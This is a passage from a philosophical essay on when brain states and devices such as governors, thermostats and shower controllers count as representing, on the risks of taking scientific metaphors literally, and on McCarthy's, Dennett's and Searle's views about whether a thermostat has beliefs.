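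Smith's second example is an error check in a computer. Alongside 32 bits of data, the computer stores the number of ones among them, say 19, which is 010011 in binary. If a cosmic ray then flips one bit of the data, there will be 18 or 20 ones, and the mismatch with the stored 19 reveals the fault. This works only if the stored number stays the same when the data changes, because a number that changed with the data would always match it.

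Smith places representation between two extremes, one where things are so tightly connected that neither can change without the other, and one where they are unconnected. A thermostat's metal strip is close to the first extreme, since it stops tracking the room once it loses contact with the air. The governor's arms don't count as representing for the same reason, since they drop if the belt to the spindle snaps. The shower controller's simulation does count, because it tracks the water along the pipe before any sensor can detect it.

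The groove in Ramsey's car is a less clear case. It guides the car without any contact with the course, but it never had such contact. In Smith's examples, the two things start out connected, separate, and later reconnect.

Smith regards the super-sunflower's behaviour as a forerunner of meaning, but doesn't claim that the plant has thoughts. He says that real representation takes a more complicated pattern of losing and regaining contact. Even as a first step, the test is awkward for perception, because perceptual mistakes can happen during contact. When Jones mistakes a cow for a horse, he can still see the cow, if only dimly. Smith could answer that Jones's state counts as a representation because it can also guide him after he has looked away.

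### Shea's account

Shea tries to say in more detail when content explains behaviour. On his account, a system has representations if three things are true of some outcome that it produces:

- **The outcome is robust.** The system produces it in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but one that also responds to light just passes.
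- **Something has stabilised the outcome.** The system produces it now because natural selection, learning or the system's own survival has favoured it. Deliberate design can take the place of this condition.
- **Inner states that bear a useful relation to the surroundings bring the outcome about.** The relation can be a correlation or a match in structure.

A state's content is then the condition whose relation to the state helps explain how the system achieves the outcome. Shea's example is a rat that finds its way to food using brain cells that track its location. If the cells fire as they would in another part of the room, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and doesn't reach the food. The content connects the brain activity to the food's position, a connection that a list of the cells and their effects on one another would leave out.

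This also rules out many unwanted correlations. Shea cites a study of a brain area that researchers had thought important because its activity correlated with an animal's decisions. When the experimenters silenced the area with a drug, the animal's behaviour didn't change. An observer could read the information from that area, but that was not evidence that the animal relied on the information there.

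Unlike Millikan, Shea doesn't require a separate consumer, and he accepts correlations as well as the structural matches that Ramsey prefers. The robustness condition presumably rules out the firing pin, which responds to only one kind of input. It probably also rules out the governor, since changes in load and steam pressure affect the arms only through the spindle's speed. Some critics still find Shea's conditions too weak. Others deny that the line he draws between the two plants marks any important difference in how we should explain them.

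### Content as a gloss or a fiction

The philosopher Frances Egan doubts that explanations in terms of content are as useful as Shea claims. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, she describes what she calls the received view of mental representation. On that view, a state's content is essential to it, so a state with different content would be a different type of state.

Egan rejects this for the everyday contents that scientists attribute to brain states. She thinks a scientific theory of a mechanism specifies which mathematical function it computes and how. Saying that its states are about edges or positions is a gloss, which theorists add to show how the computation helps the creature in its usual surroundings. If someone used the shower controller's program in a brewery, the program and its arithmetic would stay the same, but engineers would now say that a certain number represents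 the temperature of the beer. "Temperature of the beer" is a much better gloss than "price of hops", but for Egan the gloss still depends partly on what people want to explain.

Shea can accept that the arithmetic is the same in both buildings. He would say that the device's surroundings and history are facts too, and that they explain why a given number leads to a warm shower in one building and good beer in the other. Egan can also accept those facts. Shea and Egan disagree about whether the facts make it true that the state has content, or only give people a good reason to describe it that way.

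Fictionalists hold that "this cell represents an edge" is like "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street", which is false as a plain statement about the world but correct within a story. On this view, scientists can keep telling the story because it helps them predict and explain, and they would not need to find a theory of content to do so. Mark Sprevak has explored this position for representations in the brain and has raised objections to it.

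One difficulty is that people who tell a story must have thoughts about what is in it. If those thoughts have content because of representations in the brain, then at least some of those representations can't be fictional. The difficulty doesn't arise for a governor, because an engineer's ability to pretend that the arms represent the speed doesn't depend on the arms.

The table applies these tests to four cases. The controller is the one for the shower, with a sensor at the shower head.

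| Test | Oil warning light | Governor's arms | Controller's simulation | Map in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it have the function of indicating something? (Dretske) | Yes, by design | Yes, if Watt put them there to register speed | Yes, by design | Yes, by design |
| Does a consumer rely on it? (Millikan) | Yes, the driver | Yes, the valve | Yes, the rest of the controller | Yes, the reader |
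| Does it do the job of a stand-in? (Ramsey) | Only for a driver who reads it | No, they are a causal link | Yes | Yes |
| Does its user have independent access to the thing represented? (Tonneau) | Yes, if the driver knows about oil pressure from elsewhere | No | Doubtful: it has a sensor, but arguably no knowledge | Yes |
| Does it keep track when contact is lost? (Smith) | No | No | Yes, for a few seconds | Yes, if the ground hasn't changed |
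| Does its relation to the surroundings explain a robust outcome? (Shea) | Probably not, with one kind of input | Probably not, with one kind of input | Probably | The account covers inner states, not paper maps |
| Is its content a useful gloss? (Egan) | No gloss needed: people gave it a meaning | Seldom: "varies with the speed" does as well | Yes | No gloss needed: people gave it a meaning |

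## What goes wrong when a metaphor is taken literally?

Someone who doubts that the governor's arms represent anything can still say, as a figure of speech, that they "sense" the engine's speed. This does no harm until somebody reasons from it. Suppose a driver says that the cruise control is struggling with a hill, because the throttle is wide open and the car is still below its set speed. A passenger answers that it must be getting tired, and that they should switch it off for a while so that it can recover. The passenger's argument has this form:

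1. A is like B in some respect, so people call A "B".
2. Things that really are B also have a further property, P.
3. Therefore A has P.

We can't conclude that a cruise control gets tired because it "struggles" on a steep hill, since the likeness behind a metaphor may have nothing to do with the property we infer from it. The cruise control is like a struggling cyclist in making a large effort and still falling short. But cyclists get tired because of what happens in their muscles, which the cruise control doesn't have. The conclusion would follow only if everything that makes a large effort and falls short also got tired, which is false. A similar conclusion might be true, since an engine that pulls hard up a long hill can overheat. But mechanics know this from studying engines, and the word "struggling" is no evidence for it.

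### Turbayne and Davidson

In *The Myth of Metaphor* (1962), the philosopher Colin Turbayne distinguished using a metaphor, which means knowingly pretending that one thing is another, from being used by it. *Emotions, Metaphors and Reality* (2001) summarises the change as one from make-believe to belief, in which "as if" becomes "is". Turbayne's main examples were Descartes and Newton, who modelled their physics on geometry, where theorems follow necessarily from axioms. He thought they mistook this feature of their method for a feature of nature, and concluded that effects follow necessarily from causes, as in a great machine. His remedy was to try a different metaphor on the same facts. Following George Berkeley, he described what we see as a language whose signs we learn to interpret by experience. If that description fits the facts of vision equally well, nobody has to conclude from them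 that the world is a machine.

In *Colin Turbayne and the Myth of Metaphor*, Goode objects that Turbayne never explains why it is so bad to take a metaphor literally. The argument form above suggests that it is bad because it leads people to believe things for which they have no evidence, and that the harm depends on what they infer. If a driver sincerely believes that the cruise control struggles, but still maintains the car exactly as the manual recommends, the belief is odd but does the car no harm.

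Davidson's view that the words of a metaphor keep their ordinary meanings gives another reason for caution. He denied that a metaphor also has a second, hidden meaning that a good reader can work out, which many philosophers had believed. He thought a metaphor makes us notice things, much as a picture does, and that no list of sentences captures all of them. If he is right, "The cruise control is struggling" is a false sentence that hints at a likeness, and the passenger can't use either the sentence or the hint as a sound premise. The passenger would have to say what the likeness is and argue from that.

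Max Black replied that metaphors convey something that can be right or wrong. On his account, calling a man a wolf applies commonplaces about wolves to him, such as that they are fierce and hunt in packs. Black's account explains better than Davidson's how scientists can disagree over a metaphor and give reasons. But it doesn't help the passenger either, since somebody still has to check whether each commonplace is true of the man.

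### Drawing unearned conclusions

Students make mistakes like the passenger's when they reason about electricity. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (1983), Dedre Gentner and Donald Gentner compared students who thought of electric current as water in pipes with others who thought of it as a crowd moving through gates. Some questions were about resistors, which limit current. Two 10-ohm resistors on separate branches let through twice as much current as one, so together they amount to 5 ohms. Students who thought of crowds tended to do well on these questions, since two gates let more people through than one. Those who thought of water were more likely to reason that two obstructions must obstruct more than one, although picturing water in two side-by-side pipes would have given them the right answer.

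The neuroscientist Romain Brette has a more exact way to say which conclusions a metaphor supports. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, compares a good metaphor to what mathematicians call a morphism, a mapping that preserves structure:

f(a * b) = f(a) × f(b)

In some translations, combining two things and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating both and then combining them, although the two ways of combining may differ. A slide rule, for example, translates numbers into lengths so that adding two lengths gives the length for the product of the two numbers. Brette's biological example is the comparison of the heart to a pump. The pump's valves correspond to the heart's valves and its liquid to blood, and the parts affect one another in corresponding ways, so a doctor can infer that a leaking heart valve reduces the flow. But a plumber can turn a pump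 off overnight to repair it, and the correspondence gives no reason to think a surgeon could do the same to a heart.

Brette thinks biologists often infer more from a metaphor than the similarity supports. They call synapses, the connections between neurons, "plastic". A plastic object keeps its material while something outside it changes its shape, but the brain constantly replaces the proteins in its synapses and removes some synapses. Others call the genome the "book of life", which suggests that it contains the complete instructions for an organism. If it did, an egg given a nucleus from another species should grow into an animal of the donor species. When researchers tried this with related fish species, they got a kind of hybrid.

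### Explaining by relabelling

Sometimes a metaphor merely renames the thing that needs explaining. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) reprints his remark that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question". Saying that the program runs its UNDERSTAND loop does not explain how it understands a sentence.

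McDermott proposed renaming the loop G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believes it does part of what understanding requires. *Truly Part of You* describes his test on a program that stored the fact that happiness is a state of mind as a link from a node labelled HAPPINESS to one labelled STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node was empty, so renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 leaves only a link between happiness and an arbitrary code.

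Some suggestive names pass the test. If an engineer renames the two temperatures in the shower controller's simulation G0001 and G0002, a colleague can still find out what they stand for by comparing them with thermometer readings of the real water. Programmers need readable names for their work, so they would use the test only now and then.

McDermott expected that other fields had equally bad faults, and Brette's discussion of the word "algorithm" supports him. In a standard textbook, an algorithm is a sequence of computational steps that transform an input into an output. Saying that the brain runs an algorithm in this sense means that its activity goes through stages that match the steps, and this could turn out to be false. Some people defend the claim by widening "algorithm" to cover whatever happens between the senses and the muscles, which makes the claim certainly true but means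 it no longer explains anything.

### Moving the designer's knowledge into the device

A common type of smoke alarm contains a light and a sensor that the light doesn't normally reach. Smoke particles scatter some of the light onto the sensor, which sets off the alarm. The designer knew that smoke in a house often means fire, but the alarm, like the thermostat, contains only the resulting rule, which is to sound when light reaches the sensor. If we say literally that the alarm knows smoke often means fire, we might wrongly expect it to ignore burnt toast, as a person would.

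In brain research, it is usually the experimenter who knows what a neuron's firing rate corresponds to. Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second when an animal sees a vertical bar and 40 times a second when it sees a horizontal one. An experimenter who knows this can tell from the firing rate which bar is on the screen. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, accepts that "the neuron encodes the bar's angle" may be a literal description of such a result. He thinks the metaphor begins when people add that the brain decodes the signal. A literal decoder turns a signal back into the original message, as a telegraph clerk turns Morse code back into words. Activity in the animal's brain leads to more brain activity and eventually to movement, not to a statement of the angle.

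Brette also uses an argument he credits to Mirski and Bickhard. To use a code, an interpreter has to know what the signals stand for. If an animal can know about the bar only because something in its brain already knows which firing rate goes with which bar, then that knowledge needs explaining too, and so on without end. In *A comment on neural representations*, Brette imagines someone who has only ever seen dots on a radar screen. The dots represent submarines to an outsider, but to that person they are just dots.

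This argument is strong against an interpreter that has to understand the code, but some codes are read without understanding. A cell builds proteins by using chemistry alone to match each group of three DNA letters, copied into RNA, to an amino acid. A defender of neural codes can say that later stages of the brain also respond to firing rates without understanding them. This reply does not answer Brette's complaint about evidence, because a firing rate that is useful to the experimenter may still be of no use to the animal. In Shea's example, researchers could silence such a brain area without changing the animal's decisions.

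To travel on a compass course of 120° when the sun is at 150°, an animal has to keep 30° to the left of the sun. Gallistel, one of Brette's critics, says that its brain must therefore subtract one angle from the other, and concludes that the brain encodes both. Brette replies that this assumes the animal solves the problem the way a scientist would. That seems right about the subtraction. But if the animal is kept in the dark for three hours and still sets off in the right direction, although the sun has moved, something in it must have kept track of the time or the sun. That conclusion doesn't depend on how a scientist would do the calculation.

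### Sliding between two senses

Technical terms make another mistake possible, in which a word has one meaning in a premise and a different one in the conclusion. Brette describes a case in print. He had written that an organism builds up information about its surroundings, by which he meant something like knowledge. Two commentators, Schultz and Gava, objected that information cannot be built. That is true of Shannon's kind. If Y depends on X, and Z is calculated from Y alone, then

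I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

Let X be a printed page, Y a blurred photograph of it and Z the same photograph sharpened by a computer. The sharpened picture can't contain more information about the page, in Shannon's sense, than the blurred one did. But a person may be able to read only the sharpened one, and so learn more from it. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't contradict what Brette said.

"Representation" has looser and stricter uses, which gives more opportunities to take a metaphor literally. Critics and defenders of the word discussed it in the podcast *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025). One of them, the neuroscientist John Krakauer, said that researchers on the stretch reflex, which makes a muscle contract when it is stretched, rarely say that the muscle's sensors represent its position, even though the sensors' activity correlates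 with it. Researchers who find the same sort of correlation in the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning, do speak of representation. Krakauer thinks the finding is no different and that they use the word because the task involves thinking.

The bad argument goes like this: activity in a brain area represents a plan, because it varies with the plan; people think by means of representations; therefore an experiment that finds such activity has begun to explain thinking. In the first step, "represents" means that the activity correlates with the plan, but the second step relies on a much richer sense of the word. The philosopher Rosa Cao sees no harm in neuroscientists having their own sense of the word, so long as nobody confuses it with the richer one. But she says some philosophers confuse the two when they read neuroscience papers and conclude that science has found the representations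 involved in thought. Krakauer doubts that people can keep the two senses apart while using the same word for both.

### Can a brain decide or see?

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected more broadly to statements that the brain sees, decides, believes or interprets. They argued that these verbs apply to whole animals, just as keeping time is something a whole clock does, not its mainspring. They called applying such verbs to a part the mereological fallacy (mereology is the study of parts and wholes).

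Parts do share some properties with wholes, as a warm person may have warm hands, so the charge needs more support. Bennett and Hacker rely on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that we learn words like "see" together with the behaviour that justifies using them. We say that a child sees a ball because the child looks at it, reaches for it or asks for it. A brain can't do any of these things. Bennett and Hacker conclude that "the brain sees the ball" is senseless rather than false, because nothing would count as a brain seeing the ball or failing to see it.

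They accept that scientists can give old words new meanings. A "map" in the visual cortex can be an arrangement in which neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene, and in that sense the brain literally contains maps. They object that scientists then say the brain consults its maps, as if it could read an atlas. This is the same mistake as the passenger's, and their criticism of it is convincing.

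Bennett and Hacker's argument is less convincing as a ban on the words themselves. Daniel Dennett replied that parts of the brain do simpler versions of what people do, and that describing them this way has helped scientists make discoveries. Wittgenstein's idea concerns how people learn and justify words, and scientists often find ways to apply a word where its usual evidence is missing. For example, people first judged temperature by touch, but astronomers now measure the temperature of stars. Bennett and Hacker could answer that astronomers have an agreed definition of temperature, while neuroscientists have none for "decides". That would make "the brain decides" vague until somebody defines it, rather than meaningless.

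### What do brain researchers mean by "represents"?

These critics all make claims about how scientists use words, and Favela and Machery (2023) tested some of those claims in the survey in which researchers preferred causal descriptions of brain activity. They sent 14,338 emails, many of which university servers blocked, and also advertised online. They analysed the answers of 520 of the people who completed the survey: 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Almost all of the others failed an attention check, gave the same answer throughout, were not researchers, or belonged to fields with too few participants.

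Each participant read about four made-up experiments on the brain's response to faces, and rated six descriptions of the brain activity in each. Two descriptions were causal ("responds to", "processes"), one described the activity as carrying information, and three described it as standing for something ("represents", "is about", "identifies"). For three of the experiments, each participant read one of two versions, assigned at random.

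| What the experiment varied | Effect on "represents" |
|---|---|
| The activity was in a single neuron or in a whole brain area. | Very little |
| The area responded only to faces, or to houses as well. | Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when the area responded only to faces. Favela and Machery found no clear effect for neuroscientists. |
| Participants learned only of the correlation, or also that the area was part of a larger network for recognising faces. | None found |
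| Nothing: everyone read about a face area that once responded to a house. | Neuroscientists and psychologists were unwilling to say that it had misrepresented the house. |

The typical answer for "represents" was "neither agree nor disagree", and answers clustered around that midpoint rather than splitting between strong agreement and strong disagreement. Yet an overwhelming majority of participants said yes when asked whether cognition involves representations. Favela and Machery had wrongly predicted both that scientists would treat all six descriptions alike and that they would accept talk of misrepresentation.

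They conclude that the concept is unclear, because researchers don't seem to have settled what follows from applying it. They also call it confused, because researchers' reluctance to speak of misrepresentation suggests that they don't distinguish representations from natural signs such as smoke. The second conclusion is weaker. A reader of Favela and Machery (2024), in *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, suggested that scientists might just want to know more before saying that a brain has made an error, and the reply conceded that the data can't exclude this. Richmond adds that scientists may be more hesitant when philosophers are asking. The result for neuroscientists in the second row is also uncertain. The difference was in the expected direction but narrowly missed even the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059), so it isn't evidence that neuroscientists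 ignore how specific a response is.

Two people who agree that cognition involves representations may still disagree about what that means. Inman Harvey, a longtime critic of the concept, points out that one may mean that representations explain thinking, and the other that a theory of thinking has to explain them.

In the podcast, Egan argued that neuroscientists are not confused, because they mean a causal or informational relation and say "represents" to connect it with what they set out to explain, such as how a person picks up a cup without knocking it over. Machery answered that, if so, the neuroscientists surveyed would have rated "represents" like the causal descriptions, and they didn't. Krakauer replied that the survey may have made them notice a distinction they ignore in their daily work. Machery proposed to check Krakauer's claim about the prefrontal cortex by counting how often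 papers on different parts of the nervous system use the word. Those counts would be better evidence about the slide between senses, because ratings of single sentences can't show whether anyone draws bad conclusions from them.

Favela and Machery have since suggested that the imprecision may be useful, as it arguably was for "gene", because it lets people in different fields talk to one another. Krakauer, in *Where did real representations go*, calls this a sad fate for such an important concept.

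### Dismissing literal talk as metaphor

People who have learned to watch for these mistakes can make the opposite one. Electric current got its name from flowing water, but physicists now define it as the rate at which charge passes a point:

I = dQ/dt

Electrons flow through a wire that carries a current, so it is wrong to say that "current" is only a metaphor and that nothing flows. One ampere is about 6.2 billion billion electrons passing a point each second. In a copper wire with a cross-section of one square millimetre, a current of that size means the electrons drift at about 0.07 millimetres a second. Not everything about flowing water carried over to electricity. For example, a cut wire doesn't leak as a cut pipe does. But people now reason about current from its definition, and they don't have to think about rivers to use the word.

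The term "genetic code" may have been literal from the start. Brette quotes another commentator, Merker, who defines a code as a rule-governed correspondence that could have been different and still worked. The correspondence between groups of three DNA letters and amino acids fits this definition. Brette agrees that "code" seems appropriate there, but he rejects the further claim that genes encode eye colour or whole organisms.

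The philosopher Richard Boyd argued in *Metaphor and Theory Change* (1979) that some metaphors are a necessary part of a developing theory. When psychologists began to describe thought as information processing and memory as storage, they had no literal way to make the same claims, whereas teachers who compare an atom to the solar system can also explain the atom without the comparison. According to Boyd, such terms can refer to real features of the world before anyone can define them, and scientists learn what they refer to by exploring how far the likeness goes. Boyd disagrees with Davidson, who held that a metaphor expresses no special claim of its own. On Boyd's view, drawing conclusions from a word's other associations can be good research, provided that scientists treat those conclusions as guesses and test them.

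Garson defends the neural code by pointing to the physiologist Edgar Adrian, who found in the early twentieth century that sensory neurons fire faster when a stimulus is stronger. Garson doubts that Adrian could even have asked about this relation without thinking of a code. Brette answers that meteorologists study how air pressure is related to rain without supposing that one encodes the other. He adds that the metaphor led Adrian to believe that the rate of firing is what matters, which many researchers now think was a mistake. Brette's first point seems right, but his second counts against Boyd only if the metaphor kept scientists from finding the mistake.

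Carrie Figdor goes further than Boyd in *Pieces of Mind* (2018). Biologists say that fruit flies decide and that neurons anticipate rewards, and Figdor argues that they mean this literally, in the same sense as for people. The argument rests on mathematical models. In the drift-diffusion model of human decisions, evidence x builds up with random noise until it reaches one of two thresholds, a or −a:

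dx = v dt + s dW

Here v is the average rate at which evidence for the right answer builds up, s is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random step. If x starts at zero, the probability of the right choice is 1/(1 + e^(−2va/s²)), and the average time it takes is (a/v) tanh(va/s²). With s = 1, this gives:

| | v | a | Right choices | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy choice | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
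| Hard choice | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| Easy choice, more caution | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.93 |

People are slower and less accurate when a choice is hard, and more accurate when they take longer over it. In 2014, DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck reported that fruit flies also take longer and make more mistakes when telling apart two similar strengths of an odour. On Figdor's view, scientists have learned something about what deciding is, and have found it in flies too. Bennett and Hacker can't rule this out by pointing to how people used "decide" before anyone had studied deciding.

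But an equation can fit very different things. A speck of dust drifting in moving air between two sticky walls also obeys this equation, and nobody thinks the dust decides which wall to land on. Figdor could answer that x has to stand for evidence, which the dust doesn't have. In that case, the equation alone doesn't make "decides" literally true of a fly. We would first have to establish that something inside the fly is evidence about the odour.

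## Does a thermostat believe that the room is too cold?

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", ascribed beliefs to a thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). The thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK.

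He ascribed nothing else to it. The thermostat has no opinion about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo, or even whether the heat is on, and it has no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also does not understand the concept "too cold", a phrase used by the people who describe it.

McCarthy thought that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps somebody understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He considered it legitimate but hardly useful to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, since engineers understand thermostats well without doing so. He chose the example because a thermostat is simple enough to show what ascribing a belief involves, and partly to provoke people who dismiss such talk as sloppy.

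John McCarthy's rules for ascribing beliefs are stricter than the thermostat example suggests. The beliefs should be consistent, change sensibly with what the machine observes, and lead to actions that serve its goals. There should also be no more of them than its behaviour requires, which rules out ascribing any to a stone. Complexity isn't the test, since he found it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to a car, which is much more complicated than a thermostat.

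Ascribing beliefs is more useful for complicated programs. If a computer shared by many users refuses to run somebody's job, a technician can ask whether the system believes that it has just run the job, or that the user has no time left, and can test these ideas with little knowledge of the code. McCarthy also used the method at home when it was too hot upstairs. He considered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold there, or the furnace's thermostat wrongly believed that the water was cold, but neither was wrong and the cause was a stuck valve.

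But he could have asked whether either sensor was reading too low, and the plumber would have found the same valve. "Believes" also conveys more about a person than about a thermostat. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares a belief to a personality trait, a broad pattern in how someone tends to act, feel and reason. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will refuse to wear them, recoil on seeing them and think less of a friend's taste for buying them. We expect a tenant who believes that the room is too cold to shut the window, fetch a sweater or complain to the landlord, whereas we expect a thermostat that "believes" it to close a contact. McCarthy's standard is that the word should express the same information about a machine as about a person, so applying it to a thermostat seems only partly legitimate.

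### Can a feedback device have a purpose?

Talk of a thermostat's "goal" is older than talk of its "beliefs". In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed towards a goal. By a goal they meant a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock doesn't, because it runs towards no final condition. They called purposeful behaviour "teleological" when feedback controls it, as it does in a working thermostat.

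Their definition leaves out thoughts and feelings, because they wanted to study people and machines by the same methods. They compared a machine with badly adjusted feedback to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. When the patient lifts a glass of water, the hand overshoots and overcorrects in wider and wider swings until the water spills.

The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the definition covers far too much. Almost any object ends up in some relation to something else, and an observer could call that its goal. A stone that rolls into a ditch would have the purpose of reaching the ditch. The definition also leaves out some clear cases of purpose. A man may grope in the dark for matches when there are none in the room. He can't reach any matches, and no signal from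 them can guide his hand, yet he is looking for them. Taylor concluded that purpose depends on what someone wants and believes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that a scientific concept of purpose has to be recognisable from behaviour, and that the same test should apply to people and machines.

Feedback answers much of the first objection. The stone stops if a log blocks it, but if somebody opens a window, the thermostat keeps the furnace on for longer and the room stays near the set temperature. The case of the missing matches is harder to answer, and thermostats have their own version of it. When the furnace has broken down, the contact may stay closed for a week while the room remains at 12 degrees, and feedback brings the room no closer to the goal. We can still say that the thermostat is calling for heat, but only because we know what the closed contact is for. So a working thermostat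 is literally "purposeful" in the technical sense of the word, but that doesn't mean it has wants in Taylor's sense.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, tried to explain wants and beliefs themselves in terms of prediction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do:

- From the **physical stance**, you use the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics.
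- From the **design stance**, you assume that it will work as designed. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery, but not if somebody has filled it with liquid helium.
- From the **intentional stance**, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

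The intentional stance predicts people's behaviour correctly nearly all the time. It also predicts that a chess computer won't take your knight if that would lose it a rook. Dennett's central claim is that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word", and that there is nothing more to having beliefs. He holds that whether the strategy would succeed is an objective fact, even though people can choose whether to adopt it.

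A thermostat is about the simplest case. Dennett begins by granting it half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then removes most of their content. The same control mechanism, with a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so at most it believes that some A is too F.

Dennett then imagines adding to the thermostat. It gets an eye that can recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are. It learns enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December. It chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the device could do without internal reorganisation. It could no longer be attached to a water tank, for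 example, and work as before. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, and Dennett says that the device then has beliefs about heat and about this particular room.

He sees "no magic moment" between the thermostat and a person, only increasing complexity. But on his account the ordinary thermostat doesn't believe that *the room* is too *cold*, because nothing in its organisation ties its states to rooms or to cold. Its belief is about this room's heating only because somebody wired it to this boiler.

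### Are the patterns real?

If belief depends on successful prediction, whether something has beliefs might seem to depend on who is predicting. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians so clever that they could predict everything people do from physics alone. To them, we might seem no more like believers than a thermostat does to an engineer. Dennett replied that such Martians would still be missing something. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would overlook that all of them are ways of ordering the shares.

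In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts such a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list. His example is a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones, and so on. A dot-by-dot list takes 900 bits. If a printer gets nine dots wrong, you can send the short rule and then name the nine exceptions, which takes about 10 bits each, or 90 bits in all. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, naming the 225 exceptions would take 2,250 bits, more than the full list. An ideal code would still need only about 730 bits, so there is still a pattern. If half the dots are wrong, at random, no code saves anything and the pattern is gone.

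Attributing beliefs and desires to a system can save a great deal of work. Someone could, in principle, build a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. To predict its next move cell by cell, you would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. If you knew that it was playing chess, you could just look for the best move. You would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly, but Dennett thinks the saved work is worth the risk.

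He also accepts that two observers might describe the same person's beliefs differently and predict equally well overall, with nothing further to settle which is right. On his view, which he calls a mild realism, the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, but sometimes there is no fact about exactly which beliefs a person has.

We can try the test on McCarthy's thermostat, set to 20 degrees. If someone records each minute whether the contact is open or closed, a day's list takes 1,440 bits. Anyone who has the temperatures can replace the list with the rule that the contact is closed below 19, open above 21 and otherwise unchanged, so there is a real pattern. The description "it wants the room to be OK, and acts on its belief about whether it is" reproduces the list only if we add the temperatures at which the belief changes, which makes it longer than the rule. The design stance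 therefore already gives us all the compression available. For the chess computer, talk of wants saves an enormous amount of work even for someone who has the complete program.

### Searle's reply

The philosopher John Searle once asked McCarthy what his thermostat believed, and McCarthy named the three beliefs. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle admires McCarthy's courage but calls the claim an all-time favourite among exaggerations about computers.

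Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, objected to attributing beliefs to thermostats. Real beliefs, he argued, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and nothing in a thermostat corresponds to these differences. He held that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that doesn't distinguish the two has failed. The paper's Chinese room argument is that a person who knows no Chinese could follow written rules for producing Chinese answers without understanding a word, so running a program isn't enough for understanding. Searle concluded that a machine with real beliefs would need causal powers equal to those of the brain.

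According to Searle's book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), a thermostat has beliefs only in the sense that a lawn is thirsty. "I am thirsty" describes a real mental state, while "My lawn is thirsty" only describes the lawn as if it had one, because it needs water. A French sentence that means "I am thirsty" does have a meaning, but gets it from the people who use it. Searle warned that anyone who treats as-if beliefs as real will have to find minds everywhere, even in water running downhill, which behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were cleverly working out the easiest route.

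Dennett had raised the same worry. We could treat the lectern in his lecture hall as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The intentional stance then predicts, correctly, that it won't move. Dennett answered that this tells us nothing new, since we already knew that the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs to fit. In *Get Real*, Dennett (1994) adds that a single success counts for very little. With a person, we can make up any number of new predictions by asking what it would be rational for that person to do, and most of these predictions come true.

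This excludes lecterns and stones, so Dennett doesn't have to call everything a believer. It probably excludes the running water too, because "it wants to get to the bottom" yields only one kind of prediction, and we can make the same prediction from the slope. Thermostats still count as believers, but barely. Dennett gives no minimum number of predictions, and he thinks that trying to separate the real believers from the things we merely treat as believers would be an endless task.

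In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests a way to exclude thermostats as well. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and probably no single chemical process covers them all. Their common feature is that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some. With a thermostat, one mechanism covers every case, so beliefs and wants aren't needed to unite them. This fits the result of the compression test, and it gives a reason for drawing a line that doesn't depend on how clever the observer is.

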